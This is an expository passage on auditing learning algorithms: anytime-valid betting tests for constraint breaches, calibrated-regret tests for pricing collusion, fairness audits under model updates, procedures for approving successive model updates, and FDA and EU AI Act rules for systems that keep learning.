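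The test also works when the model changes. If a gap opens in round n and stays open, the expected time to an alarm is n plus a term of the same order as before. Chugg and colleagues tried this on census data by replacing a fair model with an unfair one after 400 rounds, and the betting test stayed within its false-alarm limit. They give no guarantee for a gap that opens and closes again.

Long periods of good behaviour weaken the test. After 100 rounds without a breach, the wealth in the example above is about 2 × 10^(−10), and the auditor would need 25 breaches in a row to reach 20. Resetting the wealth to 1 whenever it falls below 1 prevents this. The logarithm of the wealth then follows the same kind of recursion as the reserve, where savings beyond the full battery are lost. With resets, a false alarm will eventually occur, so the auditor controls the average time until it does. With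 an alarm level of 10,000, that average is at least 10,000 rounds, while a breach rate of 30 per cent triggers the alarm after about 60 rounds. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) uses restarts of this type to monitor credit-risk models.

The same method can test a per-round safety guarantee. If the operator claims that the probability of any breach over a whole run is at most 5 per cent, the auditor can stake its entire wealth on a breach at odds of 20 to 1. A single breach then reaches the alarm level and is evidence, at the 5 per cent level, that the code or a premise is wrong.

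Researchers have adapted these tests to other claims. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) tests for changes in a model's behaviour, and *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) checks whether observations fit a stated probabilistic model, which could be the noise model in a theorem. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) monitors a learned safety certificate while the system runs.

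But the tests depend on assumptions too. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) ran detectors of this kind on real streams of forecasts that didn't meet the assumptions behind the false-alarm guarantee. The detectors raised an alarm in all 135 runs at every threshold tried. The paper found that the automatic response to alarms caused the harm, and it recommends that operators count alarms on clean data before relying on the guarantee. An auditor should do this before connecting a test to a switch that stops the learner.

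### Testing regret from a transcript

Regret is harder to audit than violation because it depends on what other actions would have earned. Hartline and colleagues devised a test for sellers whose algorithms may keep prices above the competitive level. They argue that a seller that responds well to its market has low regret and is not colluding.

An auditor can test a seller by its calibrated regret, which is the extra profit the seller could have made by replacing each of its prices with another every time it charged that price. Ordinary regret compares the seller's profit only with what a single price would have earned over all rounds, and colluding sellers can pass a test based on it. In one example, two sellers both post 0.66, but one of them charges 0.30 to buyers it recognises as having low budgets. That seller's ordinary regret is zero or less because no single price would have earned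 it more. Its calibrated regret is positive because it would have earned more by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66.

For each round, the log (or transcript) contains the algorithm's probability of choosing each of the k prices, the price it posted and the resulting demand. The test has four steps.

1. Estimate the demand at every price in every round. For the posted price, divide the observed demand by the probability of posting it. For all other prices, enter zero.
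2. For each possible production cost, use these estimates to calculate the calibrated regret per round.
3. Within the range of costs that the regulator finds plausible, take the one with the lowest regret.
4. Add a margin for sampling error. The seller passes if the result is at most 2r, where r is the regulator's threshold.

The first step is right on average. If a price has probability 0.1 and a demand of 0.4, the estimate is 4 in a tenth of the rounds and 0 in the others. The estimates vary widely when probabilities are small, so the seller has to post every price with some minimum probability π. With a highest price of p and an error probability of α, the following number of rounds is enough for a reliable test:

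2·ln(2k²/α)·(kp/r)²·(1/π + 1)².

For ten prices up to 1, π = 0.01, r = 0.1 and α = 0.05, this is about 1.7 billion rounds, even though a regret of 0.1 is already a tenth of the highest price. Hartline, Wang and Zhang concede in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) that the method suits online markets with very frequent transactions.

The auditor's task is much easier when the log shows what every alternative would have earned. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) describes a method for auctions in which each alternative bid gives one linear inequality relating the bidder's private value to its regret. The auditor can then find all the pairs of value and regret that fit the log, with no sampling error.

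A constraint bound is easier to test than regret in either case, because violation depends only on the action the learner took, so the learner doesn't have to explore for the auditor's benefit. If the theorem bounds the total in expectation over the learner's random choices, the auditor needs a margin for chance. In the running example, the sum of the expected constraint values over 1,000 rounds exceeds the observed total by more than 39 with a probability of at most 5 per cent, so the auditor can add 39 to the observed total and compare the result with the bound.

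The 2025 paper removes the requirement to post every price. For a price the seller never posts, its test assumes the highest demand consistent with the log. Since demand can't rise with the price, this is the estimated demand at the next lower posted price, or the maximum of 1 if there is none. Hartline and colleagues prove that any test that reliably avoids underestimating regret must make this worst-case assumption. As with the noisy meter, if two situations produce the same log, the auditor must allow for the worse one.

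A seller can still pass if the regulator doesn't know its costs. The researchers simulated two sellers that used Q-learning, a common reinforcement learning method, for a million rounds. The sellers usually settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, whereas the highest competitive prices were 0.50 and 0.55. At the first seller's true cost of 0.1, its estimated regret was about 0.012. At an assumed cost of 0.3, it was 0.003. With a pass mark of 0.006, the seller would pass if the regulator considered a cost of 0.3 plausible.

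*Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026) points out that an auditor who picks the best replacement prices and scores them on the same rounds will overestimate the gain. It therefore uses one half of the log to choose the prices and the other half to measure the gain.

A transcript test evaluates only one run. Hartline and colleagues describe a seller who tosses a coin to decide whether to use a colluding algorithm. If the toss selects the non-colluding one, the seller passes, even if the auditor knows about the coin. A theorem about the learning rule covers both outcomes of the toss, so it complements the test. The original test also needs a fixed number of rounds, and its inventors left open how to make it continuous.

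Lawmakers have mostly tried to restrict what algorithms may exchange. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, criticise recent laws in California and New York for trying to suppress implicit communication between pricing algorithms. They prove that, in some games, learners with low calibrated regret inevitably generate information valuable to the players. A strict ban on such communication would therefore also rule out algorithms that compete well and would pass a test of their results.

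### Auditing a model that its owner may replace

*Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* studies how much data an auditor needs to find the updates that preserve an audited property. The auditor receives independent samples labelled by the current model, and the owner tells the auditor which class of models the next version will come from. The main property is statistical parity, the difference between two groups' rates of positive decisions.

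In a weak audit, the auditor has to estimate this difference and find one model in the new class that matches it as closely as the class allows. In a strong audit, the auditor has to find all such models. About (18/ε²)·ln(8N/δ) labelled cases are enough for a weak audit of a class of N models with error ε and failure probability δ. With N = 1,000 and ε = δ = 0.05, that is about 86,000 cases. With a million models it is only about 136,000, because the sample size grows with the logarithm of N.

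For infinite classes, the sample size depends on the SP dimension, which measures how many different ways a class can treat the two groups. Straight-line classifiers in the plane can label three suitable points in all eight possible ways, but these labelings treat the groups in only five different ways. A weak audit needs at least on the order of (SP dimension)/ε² samples, and little more than that is enough. The SP dimension is never larger than the VC dimension, the standard measure of how hard a class is to learn. If the VC dimension is infinite, neither kind of audit is possible.

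*On the Hardness of Auditing Model Properties Under Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026), the published version of this work, describes the same goals and extends the framework to prediction error and robustness. The earlier version includes tests on criminal-justice and student data. Its text gives the error in statistical parity as below 0.005 throughout, but its summary for 1,000 samples lists errors of 0.023 and 0.008, so the practical accuracy is uncertain.

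For a learner that updates every round, the owner could name the class of all policies the learner might reach. The models that pass a strong audit would then work like a safe set that the learner would have to stay inside. However, the certificate applies to the population that supplied the samples, and the proofs assume this population doesn't change. Ajarra and Basu leave audits that continue over time to future work. In *The Fair Game*, Basu and Das (2025) criticize existing auditors more broadly for assuming a fixed measure of bias and no interaction over time. They propose running an auditor and a correcting algorithm in a loop around the model, so that the measure can change as laws and norms do.

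### Approving one update after another

A regulator can instead set a procedure in advance for deciding on each update when it arrives. Testing each new version against the last one is risky because small losses accumulate. If each update is allowed to be one percentage point worse than the last, ten approved updates can make a medical algorithm ten points worse. Drug regulators call this bio-creep.

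*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) treats approval as an online learning problem. At each step, the developer proposes a new model, and the procedure divides weight among all the models so far and the option to abstain. Abstaining carries a fixed penalty, such as the cost of referring the patient to a doctor. The procedure then receives a batch of correctly labelled cases. It compares approval strategies that range from approving everything to always abstaining, and shifts weight towards those that would have done best.

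Feng proves that the average expected loss stays below the loss from abstaining plus a chosen margin, even if the developer or the environment reacts to past decisions. The proof assumes that no candidate model's loss rises more than a known amount above its recent average. Without this limit on drift, the standard bound is weak. With ten strategies, 50 updates and a loss of 0.15 from abstaining, its lowest possible value is 0.30, twice the loss from abstaining. Feng's procedure achieves the same bound while learning almost three times as fast, so it approves good updates sooner.

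In simulations with 50 updates, the procedure with twelve strategies roughly matched or beat the best fixed strategy in all four settings. One setting was designed to defeat repeated significance tests by changing the patient population whenever such a test approved a model. On hospital records from 2009 to 2019, the loss of a frozen model for predicting deaths rose from 0.08 to 0.10. Approving every quarterly update gave an average loss of 0.075, and Feng's procedure averaged about 0.08.

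Like the long-term bounds for constraints, this guarantee applies to an average, so it permits a bad quarter after several good ones. It also needs labels for a fair sample of current patients, which hospitals may not have for months.

### Rules for systems that keep learning

Feng's work was a response to a 2019 discussion paper in which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed that manufacturers describe in advance which changes they plan and how they will keep the device safe. In December 2022, Congress gave the agency explicit authority to approve these plans, now called predetermined change control plans. In its final guidance for devices with AI, issued in December 2024, the FDA asks manufacturers for a description of the planned modifications, a protocol for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised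 the plan, the manufacturer can make these changes without a new application. The plan may include changes that the software makes automatically.

Article 43 of the EU's AI Act has a similar exception for changes that the provider determined in advance. For high-risk systems that continue to learn, Article 15, as adopted in 2024, also requires developers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to take measures against such feedback loops.

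| | FDA plans | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | medical devices | high-risk AI systems in many sectors |
| What the developer fixes in advance | modifications and the protocol for testing them | changes to the system and its performance |
| Who judges the evidence | the FDA | often the provider itself, in some cases an outside body |
| Status in late 2026 | in use | due to apply to the high-risk uses in Annex III from December 2027 |

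Neither set of rules specifies whether a proved bound counts as evidence. Arguably it should, because a theorem about the learning rule covers policies that nobody could test beforehand. A manufacturer could put the learning rule and its bound, with all constants, in the plan, and use replay, checks of the premises and a betting test as the protocol. Regulators could also require such proofs. Hartline and colleagues (2025) list this requirement among the possible rules for pricing algorithms. The authority would write a formal specification, and only algorithms proved to meet it could operate.

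The case against is strongest for medical devices. The FDA's guidance favours a limited number of specific modifications that the manufacturer can verify and validate, and a learner that may reach any policy in a large set hardly fits. The theorem's constraint may also leave out what matters to patients, and its premises are about future patients whom no one has examined. Many of the bounds are too loose to rule out serious harm in a run of realistic length. Feedback loops are a further problem under the EU rules, because a regret bound does not account for how people would have reacted to different decisions.

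Regulators also have little experience with the monitoring that would have to accompany a proof. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) observes that nobody had yet used tests that allow constant checking to assess governance evidence. A proved bound is therefore more likely to succeed as support for a change plan that also includes ordinary testing. The easiest bound to defend would be a spending cap enforced by a meter and a switch, since an assessor can test both without knowing anything about the learner.
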